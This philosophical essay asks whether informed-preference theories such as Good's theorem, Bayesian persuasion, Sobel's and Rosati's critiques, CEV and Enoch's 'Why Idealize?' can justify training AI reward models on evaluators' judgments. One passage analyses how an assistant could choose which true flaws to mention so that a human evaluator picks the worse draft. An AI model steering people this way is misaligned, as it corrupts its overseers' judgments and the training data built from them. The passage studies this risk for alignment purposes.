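Finally, the evidence has to be free, meaning that looking at it has no downside and doesn't affect how well any of the options turns out. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the unqualified conclusion "clearly false" and examines what the proof assumes. The philosopher Wheeler describes the usual defense, which is that every apparent exception involves a hidden downside to learning. For example, a plot summary might spoil a surprise ending. This defense saves the theorem but limits what a developer can take from it, because whether the summary was worth having then depends on how much Mira valued the surprise, which Good's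 proof doesn't address.

The theorem is also limited to what Mira expects by her own probabilities, and a developer who predicts that help will improve her verdict is using different ones. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) prove in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* that when two people start with different opinions, each expects better evidence to bring the other, on average, closer to the opinion he started with himself. For example, suppose a developer thinks it 60% likely that B is the better draft, Mira thinks it 30% likely, and both trust a test that gives the right answer 80% of the time. The developer expects the test to raise Mira's figure to about 40%, while Mira expects it to lower the developer's to just under 50%. A developer who is confident that informed users will come to prefer a certain kind of answer may therefore be partly expressing his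 own opinion of the answers.

### When one true fact is not enough

Even when every condition is met, the theorem's guarantee holds only on average. The table shows which draft Mira picks in each of the four equally likely ways her drafts can turn out, and what that draft is actually worth to her.

| What is true | Without help | After the check on A | Knowing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| A consistent, B finished | A, 8 | A, 8 | either, 8 |
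| A consistent, B unfinished | A, 8 | A, 8 | A, 8 |
| A contradictory, B finished | A, 4 | B, 8 | B, 8 |
| A contradictory, B unfinished | A, 4 | B, 2 | A, 4 |
| Average | 6 | 6.5 | 7 |

When both drafts are flawed, the check does harm. Suppose Mira starts with A at 6 and B at 5. The assistant truthfully reports the contradiction, which lowers A to 4, and she switches to B. If she also learned that B's other storyline just stops, B would fall to 2 and she would return to A. Her unaided verdict already matched her fully informed one, and the assistant's remark moved her away from it. If the assistant had started with the flaw in B, she would have preferred A throughout. In the original story, the assistant told her four things about A and nothing about B, so she cannot tell whether she is in this position.

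In the table, the check raises the average quality of Mira's choices, but her verdicts agree with the informed ones no more often than before. She picks the better draft, or ties, in three cases out of four both without help and after the check. Her average score rises from 6 to 6.5 because the check gains her 4 points in the third case and loses her only 2 in the fourth. A defender can reply that training uses thousands of comparisons, so an occasional reversal matters little if help improves the average. This is a good answer about the quality of her choices, but it doesn't support the premise that help moves her verdict towards the informed verdict.

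They can even agree less often. For example, B's storyline might fail 60% of the time, with the book worth 2 when it fails and 9.5 when it succeeds. B's expected utility is still 5, Mira still starts with A, and checking A still raises her expected score to 6.5. Without help she picks the better draft 60% of the time, since A is better exactly when B's storyline fails. With help that falls to 50%, because she is right 60% of the time when A is consistent and she keeps it, but only 40% of the time when A is contradictory and she switches to B. Switching is still a sensible bet, because she accepts more small mistakes for the chance of a much better book.

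This matters because the reward model learns from comparisons, which record which draft won but not by how much. A developer could preserve some of the lost information by asking for scores instead, but people would then have to give scores that mean the same thing from one book to the next. Without such scores, the theorem supports the claim that users with free information make better bets by their own standards, which is somewhat different from the claim the developer needs.

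The defender who appeals to averages also assumes that the gaps in the assistant's help are roughly random. An assistant that is good at spotting contradictions but poor at spotting dull prose will consistently mark down complicated plots and let dull prose through. The reward model will then learn this bias along with the user's taste, and more data will make it learn the bias more accurately.

### Steering with true information

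Selection can also be deliberate. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, ask how much one person can gain by controlling what another learns, when the second is perfectly rational and knows what the first is doing. In their example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, while the judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Both initially put the probability of guilt at 0.3. The prosecutor chooses the investigation, including which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, but must by law report the full outcome honestly.

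If he investigates nothing, the judge always acquits, because innocence is more likely. If he orders an investigation that settles the matter, she convicts 30% of the time. His best choice is a test that always comes out "guilty" for a guilty defendant, and comes out "guilty" for three innocent defendants in every seven. Among 100 defendants, this gives a guilty result for all 30 who are guilty and for 30 of the 70 who are innocent. By Bayes's rule, the probability of guilt after such a result is

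> 0.3 × 1 / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5,

which leaves the judge exactly indifferent. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she then does what the prosecutor wants, and a slightly more accurate test would give her a positive reason to. She convicts 60 people in 100 while knowing that only 30 are guilty.

The judge has reasoned correctly. Bayes's rule requires her possible later probabilities of guilt to average out to her earlier one, 0.3. They do, because 60% of the time she ends up at 0.5, and 40% of the time at 0. The rule places no other limit on how her beliefs are distributed, and the prosecutor takes advantage of this by making as many results as possible just convincing enough for her to convict. He makes the remaining 40% as damaging to his case as they can be, since an acquittal is equally bad for him whether she was nearly ready to convict or certain of innocence.

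The judge does as well with the prosecutor's test as she would with no investigation. With no investigation, she would acquit everyone and be right about the 70 innocent defendants and wrong about the 30 guilty ones. With the test, she correctly convicts the 30 guilty defendants and acquits the 40 innocent ones who test innocent, so she is again right about 70, but she convicts the other 30 innocent defendants. Good's theorem still holds, because the free information left her expected utility unchanged rather than lowering it. A full investigation would have made her right every time, adding 30 correct verdicts. The test also changes her 30 errors from wrongful acquittals to wrongful convictions, which she considers equally bad but the innocent people in prison probably would not.

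Her standard of proof makes a great difference. If she convicted only at 90% confidence, the prosecutor's test could give a guilty result for at most about 3 of the 70 innocent defendants and still persuade her. She would then convict about 33 in 100 defendants instead of 60, and most of the 33 would be guilty. In general, Kamenica and Gentzkow find that the sender gains if the receiver doesn't already favor his preferred action and a small change in her beliefs wouldn't change her decision. Many evaluators are in this position, with a mild preference that a weak hint wouldn't shift. In their model, closer agreement between sender and receiver sometimes reduces how much the sender communicates, so an assistant whose goals are close to the user's wouldn't necessarily tell her more.

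The prosecutor has to commit to an investigation before he knows what it will find. An assistant can inspect both drafts before deciding what to mention, which is more dangerous to a user who doesn't realize it. Suppose an assistant mentions the contradiction in A only when B is flawed too, either because its training went wrong or because somebody wants the worse draft to win. If Mira mistakes this for the routine check, she takes silence to mean that A is consistent. She then gets 8 in each of the first two cases of the table, 4 in the third, where the assistant doesn't mention a contradiction she needed to know about, and 2 in the fourth. Although everything the assistant told her was true, her average is 5.5, which is lower than the 6 she would have had without help.

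If she knew the assistant's rule, she would infer from the remark that B was also flawed and would stay with A, which brings her average back to 6. So telling users how an assistant selects its remarks helps, but only to a degree, because Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge understands the prosecutor's strategy perfectly and still does no better than she would have done without the evidence.

### Stating a fact one way or another

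So far Mira has received each fact as a change in a score. Real assistants use words, and sometimes pictures or charts, which raises a difficulty for defining an informed preference by exposure to the facts. Brandt had proposed that "good" should mean what is rational to desire, and that people could discover this through the "value-free reflection" of his cognitive psychotherapy. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, objects that a person can only reflect on a fact under some representation. She has to think of it in certain words, imagine a scene, or look at a number. Different representations of the same fact can affect her desires differently, and nothing about the fact makes one of them the neutral version. "What she would want after confronting the facts" is therefore incomplete until somebody chooses how to present the facts to her.

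Brandt's demand for vividness narrows the choice of how to represent the facts but does not remove it. A smoker can picture his damaged lungs, his children at his funeral, or the bare bedside table where he used to keep his cigarettes. All three scenes show consequences of the same disease, and he can make each as vivid as he likes. Railton's advisor faces the same choice, because Railton also imagines a standpoint that is "fully and vividly informed" (quoted in Loeb 1995). Brandt continued to rely on the idea of a proper representation. His essay in *Preferences* (Fehige and Wessels 1998) lists seven ways a preference can be defective, the first of which is inadequate representation of facts. To apply that test, one must already know what an adequate representation would be.

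An experiment on medical choices suggests how much the wording can matter. McNeil, Pauker and Sox (1982), with their co-author Amos Tversky, report it in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*. They asked 238 outpatients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine having lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation therapy. Some respondents read how likely patients were to be alive at various times after treatment, and others read how likely they were to have died. Tversky and Daniel Kahneman later printed the figures in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986):

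| Out of 100 patients | Surgery: alive | Surgery: dead | Radiation: alive | Radiation: dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| after treatment | 90 | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| after one year | 68 | 32 | 77 | 23 |
| after five years | 34 | 66 | 22 | 78 |

Tversky and Kahneman report that 18% of people who read about survival chose radiation over surgery, compared with 44% of people who read about deaths. Both groups had the same information, since anyone who knows that 90 out of 100 patients survived an operation can work out that 10 died. McNeil and colleagues found that the survival wording made surgery substantially more attractive in all three populations, including physicians, so medical training did not remove the effect. A plausible explanation is that surgery carries an immediate risk, and "10 die" draws more attention to that risk than "90 live" does.

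Good's theorem doesn't help here because it assumes a reasoner who updates correctly. Restating survival figures as mortality figures gives such a reasoner no new information, so it should not change their judgment. Some of the respondents did not reason that way. Their responses might be defensible in a clinic, where a doctor who talks about survival may be hinting that the news is good, which would make the wording itself evidence. This defense is less plausible for physicians answering a questionnaire about an imaginary illness.

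The study also varied two things that do change the information. Respondents found surgery more attractive when it was named than when it was unlabeled, and when they read average life expectancies rather than cumulative probabilities. The name could bring in useful background knowledge or prejudice about the two treatments, and we cannot tell which from the choices alone. Life expectancy reduces survival over time to one number, which hides that surgery has a lower survival rate after one year but a higher one after five. A patient who wants above all to see her daughter's wedding next spring needs the probabilities. An assistant summarizing a long novel must similarly decide which details a reader can do without.

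### When vividness distorts

In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), the philosopher Allan Gibbard gives reasons to doubt that more vivid representations are better because they convey more of what a fact involves. An honest civil servant turns down bribes without giving them much thought. If he dwelt vividly on what the money could buy him, he might begin to accept them. In another case, a person enjoys eating with friends, but a vivid awareness of everyone's digestion would put them off company at meals. Nothing in either picture is false, and the facts bear on the choice at least to the extent that they are facts about bribes and dinners. Yet few people would conclude that the civil servant has discovered what he really wanted, or that the diner has learned something about the value of friendship.

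Brandt could reply that the civil servant has pictured only half of the matter, and that his honesty might return if he also pictured his trial and the people his corruption would hurt. The diner's disgust might also wear off with repetition, as it does for many medical students. These are fair points, but the reply makes what is good for the civil servant depend on which images happen to affect him most. If the picture of a new house still outweighed the picture of a courtroom, Brandt's test would count in favor of the bribe, and the civil servant's earlier habit of not dwelling on bribes looks more sensible than the exercise that replaced it.

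Gibbard's contribution to Fehige and Wessels's volume starts from the truism that the preferable of two things is the one it is rational to prefer. For the diner, the question is then whether digestion is a good reason to avoid dinner parties, and thinking about digestion for longer or more vividly will not answer it. An evaluator's assistant faces the same problem with the remark about the bereaved reader. It could note in one sentence that the ending might upset people who have recently lost someone, or describe a widow closing the book in tears. The description will probably move Mira more, but deciding whether it moves her by the right amount requires a view about how much a reader's grief should count against a novel.

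### Several versions and both sides

The natural remedy for Velleman's problem is to give people more than one representation. A hospital can print survival and mortality side by side, and a developer can ask evaluators the same question in two wordings and keep only the answers that agree. The cancer figures allow a rough estimate of how many people would answer the same way under both wordings. If the mortality wording only ever moves people towards radiation, 18% of respondents would choose radiation under either wording, 56% would choose surgery under either, and the remaining 26% would follow the wording. For the 74% whose choice stays the same, it doesn't matter which of the two wordings is neutral.

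Showing people the survival and mortality figures together would still help, because "90 live, 10 die" states both outcomes. McNeil and colleagues suggest that just making doctors and patients aware of the effect could reduce bias. But the combined table also has its own order and emphasis, and some people will still give more weight to ten deaths on the operating table than to the extra survivors five years later. That might be a bias or a reasonable fear of dying soon. If a developer discards these people's answers because they vary, the remaining data will be more consistent but will leave out the people who found the choice hardest.

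In a book on the full-information account, Egonsson asks whether it is possible to design a neutral information requirement. For the selection of facts, the obvious candidate is balance, which means that if the assistant examines A, it should examine B as well. This works completely in the table of Mira's drafts, because the only facts that matter are two flaws and the assistant reports both. She picks the better draft every time and raises her average to 7. With hundreds of facts to choose from, the assistant needs a way to measure balance. Making four remarks about each draft would treat them equally by number, but it would be misleading if A has one flaw that ruins the book and B has four misprints. Giving each flaw attention in proportion to its importance would be better, but the assistant would then have to know how important originality, consistency and the feelings of the bereaved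 are to Mira, which is a large part of what her verdict was supposed to reveal.

Developers could leave the balancing to competition, as in a debate between two AI systems. If one assistant hid the unfinished storyline in B, its opponent would have a strong reason to mention it. Kartik and colleagues' results suggest that whether this works depends on the incentives. In their model, when disclosing information lowers a sender's payoff, each sender discloses less if it expects the others to disclose more, and adding a sender can leave the person receiving the information worse off. When hiding or falsifying information lowers the payoff instead, more openness from one sender encourages more from the others. A debate that penalizes concealment is therefore more likely to inform the judge than one in which each true criticism takes a lot of effort to find and present.

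Balance is easiest to achieve in a case like the long contract. One true remark can mislead there too, since page 900 may bind the clients for five years while page 1,200 lets them leave at a month's notice. But the contract is finite, so an assistant can find and report every clause about leaving. Wording also matters less, because clients who wanted to be free after one year will reject a five-year term however it is phrased. With a novel, an assistant can keep finding true things to say about either draft indefinitely, so whoever decides when it should stop needs some idea of what makes a novel good.

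## Whether there is a single fully informed judgment

An assistant with unlimited time could avoid the question of when to stop by telling Mira everything. If knowing everything led her to a single verdict, that would be the one her earlier, partly informed verdicts were supposed to approach. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, denied that it would for the largest choices people make, those between whole ways of living, and called the full-information approach "unworkable". Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, reached a similar conclusion. She began with the common thought that people could evaluate their options well if they had enough information about all of them at the same time. Both philosophers doubt that anyone could have all that information at once.

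### Lives that nobody can compare from one standpoint

Suppose that Nora, who is 25, is choosing between three lives. She could enter an enclosed convent, become a war reporter, or take over her parents' farm. On a full-information account, the best life for her is the one that her fully informed self would choose, either for herself or for Nora. Sobel's argument that there may be no such choice goes like this:

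1. The informed self has to know what each life would be like for Nora.
2. There are lives that a person can judge only by living them.
3. Living one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias.
4. So no single standpoint allows the informed self to judge all the lives accurately.

A person may not have to live a life in order to judge it. A doctor who has never had a migraine knows that migraines are bad, and Nora could learn about nuns' lives from a hundred of their memoirs. But she has to compare the lives, which takes more than knowing that each has good and bad in it. If the memoirs describe terrible loneliness in the third winter and a deep peace after ten years, she must decide how much loneliness the peace would be worth. Someone who has felt neither could easily get this wrong.

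The claim that one life can spoil another is more convincing. A reporter who has spent ten years under shellfire can still enter a convent, but she won't experience its silence the way a woman who entered at 25 does. The life open to Nora is the younger woman's, and contentment in it may depend partly on not having seen certain things. Sobel, quoted in Murphy (1999), writes that the limitations which full information removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". Murphy compares this with an older complaint about the imaginary people who choose principles of justice in Rawls's theory. Critics such as Michael Sandel found these people too abstract because they lack the particular circumstances that make decisions possible.

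Rosati's version is about character. Norlin (1995), in a review of her paper, explains it by contrasting the choice of a life with the choice of an ice cream. Picking licorice over peach leaves a person's tastes unchanged, but someone who chooses between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness is also choosing which sensibilities to develop and which to stifle. An ordinary person must already be a certain sort of person to appreciate either life fully. An advisor who could appreciate both would have to be so "chameleon-like" that she had no character of her own from which to prefer one. Norlin objects that Rosati shows only that trying to imagine such an advisor leads to difficult problems, not that such an advisor is impossible.

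A defender can add that people rarely compare things by experiencing them at the same time. Most people know whether they like chocolate or strawberry better without tasting both at once. But this reply yields a single answer only if it replaces preference with pleasure. If the question were only which life feels better from the inside, an informed Nora could recall each one and rank them, and anyone else who had felt the same things should rank them roughly the same way. A full-information account instead defines Nora's good by what she would *want*, and two people who agree about how pleasant a convent is can still disagree about whether to live in one.

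### Living every life in turn

One could try to give the informed self, Nora+, direct experience of all three lives. In a serial version, she lives them one after another and remembers the earlier ones. By the time she enters the convent, she has already buried colleagues and raised cattle, so she doesn't experience the convent as Nora would. Even her father's death, which happens in all three lives, would surprise her only once.

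Sobel therefore turns to an *amnesia model*, in which Nora+ forgets her earlier lives whenever she starts a new one and recovers all her memories at the end. In an article on the forum LessWrong, Muehlhauser and Williamson report that he presents this as the most plausible way for her to gain the experience she needs. They discuss four objections he raises to ideal-advisor accounts, two of which concern this model.

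The objection Muehlhauser and Williamson call "too many voices" is that a person's idealized selves may disagree. Nora's outlook changes with age, so a fully informed Nora at 25, another at 40 and another at 60 may give conflicting advice. This objection doesn't depend on amnesia. Treating any one age as authoritative seems arbitrary, and combining the selves' advice requires a rate at which to trade one self's wishes against another's. Muehlhauser and Williamson think it unlikely that the idealized selves would all agree, and think that anyone who claims they would needs to give a substantial defense.

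In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist describes the same problem on a smaller scale. Someone considering marriage knows that they will prefer being single if they marry and being married if they stay single. They could know every relevant fact and still be in this position. Because their preference depends on which option they take, it does not give them a stable standard for choosing.

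Another objection is that Nora+ may be unable to judge her lives properly when her memories return. She suddenly remembers thirty years of evening prayers, but as someone who also remembers the war and the farm, and recalling a life from such a different point of view may be too unlike living it. People often seem to judge earlier parts of their own lives, such as their school days, reasonably well. However, they grew gradually from child into adult, whereas Nora+ has to judge lives that formed her in incompatible ways.

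The process might also drive her insane. Muehlhauser and Williamson point out that defining an idealized self as sane may not help, because perhaps anyone similar enough to Nora to set the standard for her good would go mad from the experience. A defender can give Nora+ a much sturdier mind, but each such change makes it less obvious why Nora+'s wishes should settle what is good for Nora.

Finally, Nora+ might conclude that the actual Nora would be better off dead. Sobel's point is that she may judge Nora's life by how much worse it is than her own, which differs from the earlier worry that an informed self would despise the actual one for not appreciating caviar. Muehlhauser and Williamson compare her to a person imagining life after an accident that has caused severe mental damage. Such a person may focus on how much worse that life would be than their present one and overlook how good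 it would be in itself. Nora+ remembers being fairly happy as Nora, which should count for something, but she has since lived much richer lives, and those may be what biases her.

### Whether the informed person is still Nora

Nora might reject Nora+'s advice because Nora+ is someone else. Shemmer reports that Rosati considers a woman who contends that her fully informed self is "not really her". Rosati does not treat this objection as decisive. She doubts that the informed self must be the same person in the ordinary sense, and suggests that it may be enough if the informed standpoint answers the concerns that led someone to seek it. She also worries that becoming fully informed would require so many changes to a personality that some of them might introduce traits no one should want in an adviser. For example, Nora+ might become cold and recommend the farm because she no longer cares about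 the people a reporter could help.

Rosati also objects that full-information accounts identify a person with her current motivations, although she may have ideals that conflict with them and may be asking what kind of person to become. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies by treating personal ideals as part of a person's motivational system. If Nora wants to be braver, the idealization would then start from that wish along with other facts about her. This answers the complaint that the account leaves out her ideals, but it does not determine which Nora+ would result, since a wish to be braver could lead her to a war zone or to a vow of lifelong obedience.

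In the paper on Brandt that raised the problem of representation, Velleman also argues that no actual person could know everything unless their psychology changed a great deal. Many different changes would be enough, and a person might want different things depending on which change was made. "What Nora would want if she knew everything" would then have several answers, and a philosopher who specifies one method of changing her may also be choosing the answer.

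Loeb argues instead that no single theory can adequately accommodate the two intuitions that make full-information theories attractive. One, about motivation, is that a person's good must be able to appeal to that person. The other, about knowledge, is that people judge better when they know more. Brandt and Railton try to accommodate these intuitions in different ways, and Loeb thinks neither succeeds.

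The tension appears when we vary how much Nora+ knows. If she has only the information available today, as on Brandt's account, she may stay close enough to Nora for her wishes to appeal to Nora. But then what is good for Nora depends on the state of science in her lifetime, which Loeb finds implausible. If Nora+ knows everything, as on Railton's account, that dependence disappears, but her wishes may mean nothing to Nora. Loeb also notes that repeated exposure can itself change a reaction, for instance by making someone bored or bitter. Brandt's procedure depends on repetition, so its answer could vary with the number of repetitions.

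Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, is inclined to accept Sobel's and Rosati's arguments against Railton's account but offers an independent one. David is miserable in a foreign country and wants to turn on the radio, though it has only boring news. He doesn't know that there is a music festival near his apartment. Zhuang asks how anyone could tell whether the idealized David would want him to go. Judging by whether David loves music now would give the wrong answer for people who have never heard music but would love it. The idealized David might have become a fan through experience that the actual David lacks, but if David has no feeling for music now, it seems odd to say that going would be good for him. So the actual David and the idealized David may disagree even about how to spend one evening.

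### A choice that changes the chooser

Nora+ requires an impossible amount of experience, but the philosopher L. A. Paul raises a similar problem about choices that many people actually face. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she argues that some experiences are transformative in two ways. They teach people something they could not have learned otherwise, and they change what they care about most.

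Paul's best-known case is the decision to have a first child. Before the birth, a woman can read about sleepless nights and talk to other parents, but on Paul's view she cannot know what being a parent will be like for her. Having the child may also change her preferences so deeply that she comes to value things she doesn't care about now. She would therefore have to become a parent to get some of the information she needs to make an informed choice, and by then she may be judging by different preferences. A woman who is happy without children and one who is happy as a mother might each sincerely say that her choice was right.

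Critics reply that people can use evidence about others. If most parents with similar circumstances and temperaments are glad they had children, a person like them has reason to expect that she would be too. Paul accepts that such evidence exists but thinks a person who relies on it alone is no longer choosing by imagining her own future from the inside. She suggests people can instead decide whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they would become. This may be a sensible way to decide, but it does not identify a fully informed preference about the outcome, because a person can know whether she wants to find out without knowing how she will feel about what she finds.

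### Limiting the information to the choice

Many choices involve nothing like this, and a defender could require less information. Norlin thinks Rosati's arguments apply only to accounts that require a person to know everything about her options. If "fully informed" meant that she knew everything she was *capable* of knowing, Rosati might accept the result. Rosati mentions "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. Nora could meet those conditions on a good day after a few months of research.

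Fifteen years after his attack, Sobel described the purpose of idealization in a way that suits this proposal. *Subjectivism and Idealization* holds that the informed person gets extra information and experience so that she understands accurately what the option she is considering would be like. Sobel's model is a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers might clean her palate between flavors, make sure she is equally hungry each time, and vary the order so that a trace of toothpaste doesn't always affect the same flavor. They don't need to give her the experience of other careers or other centuries. In a postscript added when his 1994 paper was reprinted in a book, Sobel was no longer sure that a theory like his requires putting so much experience into one mind.

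The proposal removes the danger of madness and restored memories, because nobody has to live thousands of lives. It works well when a person can try the options without changing much, but less well when each option is a whole way of life. To understand what the convent would be like, Nora needs to know what it is like to have been there for thirty years, and that information is relevant to her choice. Even with the information limited to her three options, she cannot live any one of those lives without becoming a different judge of the others.

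Partial information also allows more than one informed verdict, because there are many ways to be partly informed. Mira's verdict on the two drafts, for example, changed depending on which of their flaws she had heard about. The ice cream testers can stop when further tests no longer change the result. For a novel there may be no such point, and then "Mira's informed verdict" has a definite meaning only after someone has decided which facts are relevant to the choice.

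### A parliament of possible selves

Another defense is to accept that there are many informed selves and look for a way to combine them. It comes from work on advanced AI, where a designer may need a procedure that a machine could carry out. In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that such a machine should act on humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition* (CEV), which he described as what people would wish for if they had more knowledge and quicker minds, had become the people they hoped to be, and had matured further together. *Extrapolation* here means working out how people's wishes would develop under these changes. He limited CEV to cases "where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges".

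Yudkowsky explained the basic procedure in a comment on Muehlhauser and Williamson's article. The machine observes a person and builds a model that predicts her decisions. If she is about to drink bleach because she thinks it is water, an accurate model predicts that she will drink it. The machine then separates what she ultimately values from what she believes, replaces her beliefs with its own more accurate ones, and runs the model again. The model now predicts that she would choose water. Yudkowsky acknowledged that an accurate model of a person would be very messy and that it would be hard to get coherent advice from it. The bleach case is easy partly because the drinker's desire for water is already settled. Correcting any false beliefs Nora had about convents would not settle how her values would develop if she lived in one.

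CEV concerns humanity as a whole, but Muehlhauser and Williamson note that finding it may first require finding something similar for each individual, which they call personal CEV. This looks like an ideal-advisor account, so Sobel's objections seem to apply. Muehlhauser and Williamson reply that an ideal-advisor account has to give a clear and plausible answer in every case because it defines what is good for someone. Personal CEV, they argue, is only meant to help a machine find out with reasonable accuracy what is of value to a person, so some mistakes are acceptable.

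Muehlhauser and Williamson then propose a *parliamentary model*, inspired by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A machine simulates many versions of Nora, starting from different times in her life and developing along different paths. Some of these versions form a parliament, whose members vote on what to recommend and can trade votes. They think this model avoids the objection that there are too many voices, because the parliament combines them. No member lives several lives and forgets them, so the objections about restored memory and madness no longer apply in their original form. Muehlhauser and Williamson concede that the members might still look down on the actual Nora's life.

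A parliament's decision can depend heavily on its rules. Suppose one of three members has spent her life in the convent, one on the farm and one as a reporter, and each prefers her own life. The nun ranks the farm second because it is quiet, the farmer ranks reporting second because reporters can marry, and the reporter ranks the convent second because it takes conviction.

| Member | First | Second | Third |
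|---|---|---|---|
| Nun | convent | farm | reporting |
| Farmer | farm | reporting | convent |
| Reporter | reporting | convent | farm |

Two of the three prefer the convent to the farm, two prefer the farm to reporting, and two prefer reporting to the convent, so each option loses to one of the others by two votes to one. If the parliament votes on two options first and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins, so whoever decides the order of the votes also decides which life is chosen for Nora.

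Trading could break the deadlock if some members care more than others. Suppose the nun rates her options 10, 6 and 0 in order of preference, the farmer 10, 5 and 0, and the reporter 10, 4 and 0. The farm wins with 16 points, against 15 for reporting and 14 for the convent. If the reporter's feelings are really twice as strong, so that her scores count double, reporting wins with 25 points, against 18 for the convent and 16 for the farm. Muehlhauser and Williamson recognize this difficulty in discussing how to combine voices, and compare it to the familiar problem of measuring one person's wellbeing against another's. Vote trading lets the members bargain, but somebody still has to decide how much bargaining power each member starts with.

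The result also depends on which members are chosen. If two more reporters join, reporting beats the farm by three votes to two and the convent by four to one. Muehlhauser and Williamson warn that if most of Nora's possible lives would drive her insane, choosing members at random could let insane members decide the vote. They also point out that no member has lived all the other lives, so members may misjudge them. Finally, they note that simulating people in enough detail may create beings to whom the designers have obligations.

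These problems are less serious for a method of finding things out than for a definition. Muehlhauser and Williamson say they would consider themselves better informed about their own values if they knew how their parliaments had voted, and that seems right. If the nun, farmer and reporter all agreed that Nora should not take a dull office job, she would have good reason to believe them. But if they split three ways, she learns mainly that her values could develop in different directions. The parliament's decision could then be accurate only if there were a fact about what is best for her, and the members' preferences do not supply one.

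A more modest view is that there is a fully informed verdict exactly where the informed selves agree. A definition of baldness can be useful without classifying every head, and an account of what is good for Nora could be useful without ranking the convent and the farm. Yudkowsky's convergence condition suggests the same approach. Developers could follow it in training by letting evaluators answer "neither is better", but the next system would then get no guidance from many choices.

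### What remains when the help is small

The objections that full information could drive a person mad or leave them with the memories of a hundred lives don't apply to an assistant that makes four remarks about a book. The remaining objections come from ordinary changes in a person, such as aging and learning. They hardly apply to judging whether a program sorts a list correctly. The same programmer at 25 and at 60 will agree that a broken program fails if they have the same purpose in mind, and learning about one bug doesn't spoil their ability to recognize another. Their view of whether the code is elegant could still change, but the user may not have asked for elegance.

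A novel lies in between. Mira may love draft A at 25 and find it sentimental at 60, or be unable to bear its ending after a death in her own family. Reading A first also affects how she reads B, and she cannot undo that. Developers can handle this order effect much as Sobel's ice cream testers do, by giving different readers the drafts in different orders. This evens out the effect across many comparisons but doesn't remove it from any one of them. To average Mira's judgments as her taste changes, developers must first decide how much the older Mira's opinion should count.

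An assistant's help with a career plan can be as brief as its help with choosing a novel, even though the career would change the user's whole life. Suppose Nora is choosing between life in a convent and life on a farm. An assistant can reliably tell her that the convent doesn't accept women over 35, which might settle the matter. But if the facts leave both options open, a few more facts won't give her the judgment of a woman who has lived both lives.

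| Objection | Does it need full information? | Novel | Program with a fixed purpose | Career plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selves at different ages disagree | no | yes, as tastes change | no | yes |
| One experience colors the next | no | yes, through reading order | hardly | yes |
| Restored memories distort judgment | yes | no | no | no |
| The experience causes madness | yes | no | no | no |
| The informed self thinks the actual self better off dead | yes in this form | only as contempt for earlier tastes | no | only as contempt for a modest life |
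| The informed self is a different person | yes in its strongest form | rarely | no | yes, if the career would remake the user |
| The choice changes the chooser | no | rarely | no | often |
| Different ways of informing a person give different verdicts | no | yes | rarely | yes |

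## Why an informed judgment should overrule an actual one

Suppose none of these problems arises for Mira's two drafts. There is exactly one verdict she would give if she knew everything about them, and it is B. This morning, knowing much less, she prefers A. A developer who trains a system on B and claims to serve Mira needs a reason why the preference she would have should count for more than the one she has. For the legal contract, it is reason enough that the preference she would have is better informed. But the philosopher David Enoch argued in *Why Idealize?* (2005) that people who define a person's good by that person's desires cannot easily give this reason.

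### A watch that makes the time

Enoch points out that charging a watch's battery and cleaning its mechanism make sense because the time does not depend on the watch, and a watch in good order shows it more reliably. He then imagines that the watch's reading determined the time, so that if the hands pointed to three, it would be three o'clock because they pointed there. Cleaning the watch might then change the time, but it could not make the watch more accurate, since "whatever the reading would be, that would be the right reading".

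A judgment *tracks* a fact when the fact holds independently of the judgment, and it *constitutes* the fact when the judgment makes it so. A doctor's diagnosis tracks a disease, so more training makes diagnoses more accurate. When two parents name their daughter Ada, their decision constitutes the fact that this is her name. They might have chosen a name that suited her better, but study could not have helped them discover her name, because she didn't have one until they chose it.

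Subjectivists about wellbeing, in Sobel's sense, hold that the right sort of desire makes a thing good for a person. Enoch presents them with a dilemma. If they appeal to actual desires, they stay true to the thought that value comes from desire, but they must say that the woman who longs to marry her incompatible sweetheart would benefit from the doomed marriage. If they appeal to informed desires, their conclusions are more believable, but the obvious reason to consult a better-informed person is that she is a better judge of what is already the case. The marriage would then be bad for the woman before any version of her rejected it, and her informed desire would only be evidence of this.

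### What else could justify the improvement

Sobel sets out three further justifications that Enoch considers on the subjectivist's behalf. One is that informed desires give the right results. Enoch grants this for the sake of argument, but replies that many theories could match the right results without explaining them. Someone who has seen all of last year's lottery numbers can write a formula that produces every one of them, but the formula won't explain why those balls came out. Enoch thinks subjectivists have done something similar, starting from actual desires and patching the theory wherever it gave an embarrassing answer.

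Sobel thinks it unlikely that philosophers came to idealize in order to rig their theories to produce answers they had already chosen. A common complaint about full-information accounts is that nobody can work out what a fully informed person would want. Anyone rigging a theory would surely pick a test whose results were easier to predict.

Another justification, which Enoch takes from the philosopher David Lewis, appeals to how people ordinarily think about what is good for them. When they are unsure about an option, they try to imagine it more fully, and they trust their desires most where they know the options well, as with food. Enoch accepts this, but he thinks most people also assume, perhaps wrongly, that some things are good for them whatever they want. He thinks they imagine an option more fully to try to find out whether it is one of those things. If he is right, the habit does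 not support the view that desire creates value.

The last justification is more defensible. A subjectivist can agree that ordinary thinking contains this assumption, reject it as a mistake, and propose a revised idea of value that keeps as much of the old practice as possible. People would still reflect before choosing, but they would no longer believe that reflection detects anything independent of them. Enoch concedes that his arguments don't undermine this revisionary approach. He does not endorse it, but he officially concludes only that non-revisionary accounts are unlikely to be able to justify their idealizations without seeming arbitrary. Sobel notes that this weakens the attack considerably, because Lewis, Brandt, Railton and other prominent subjectivists offered their theories as revisions of this kind.

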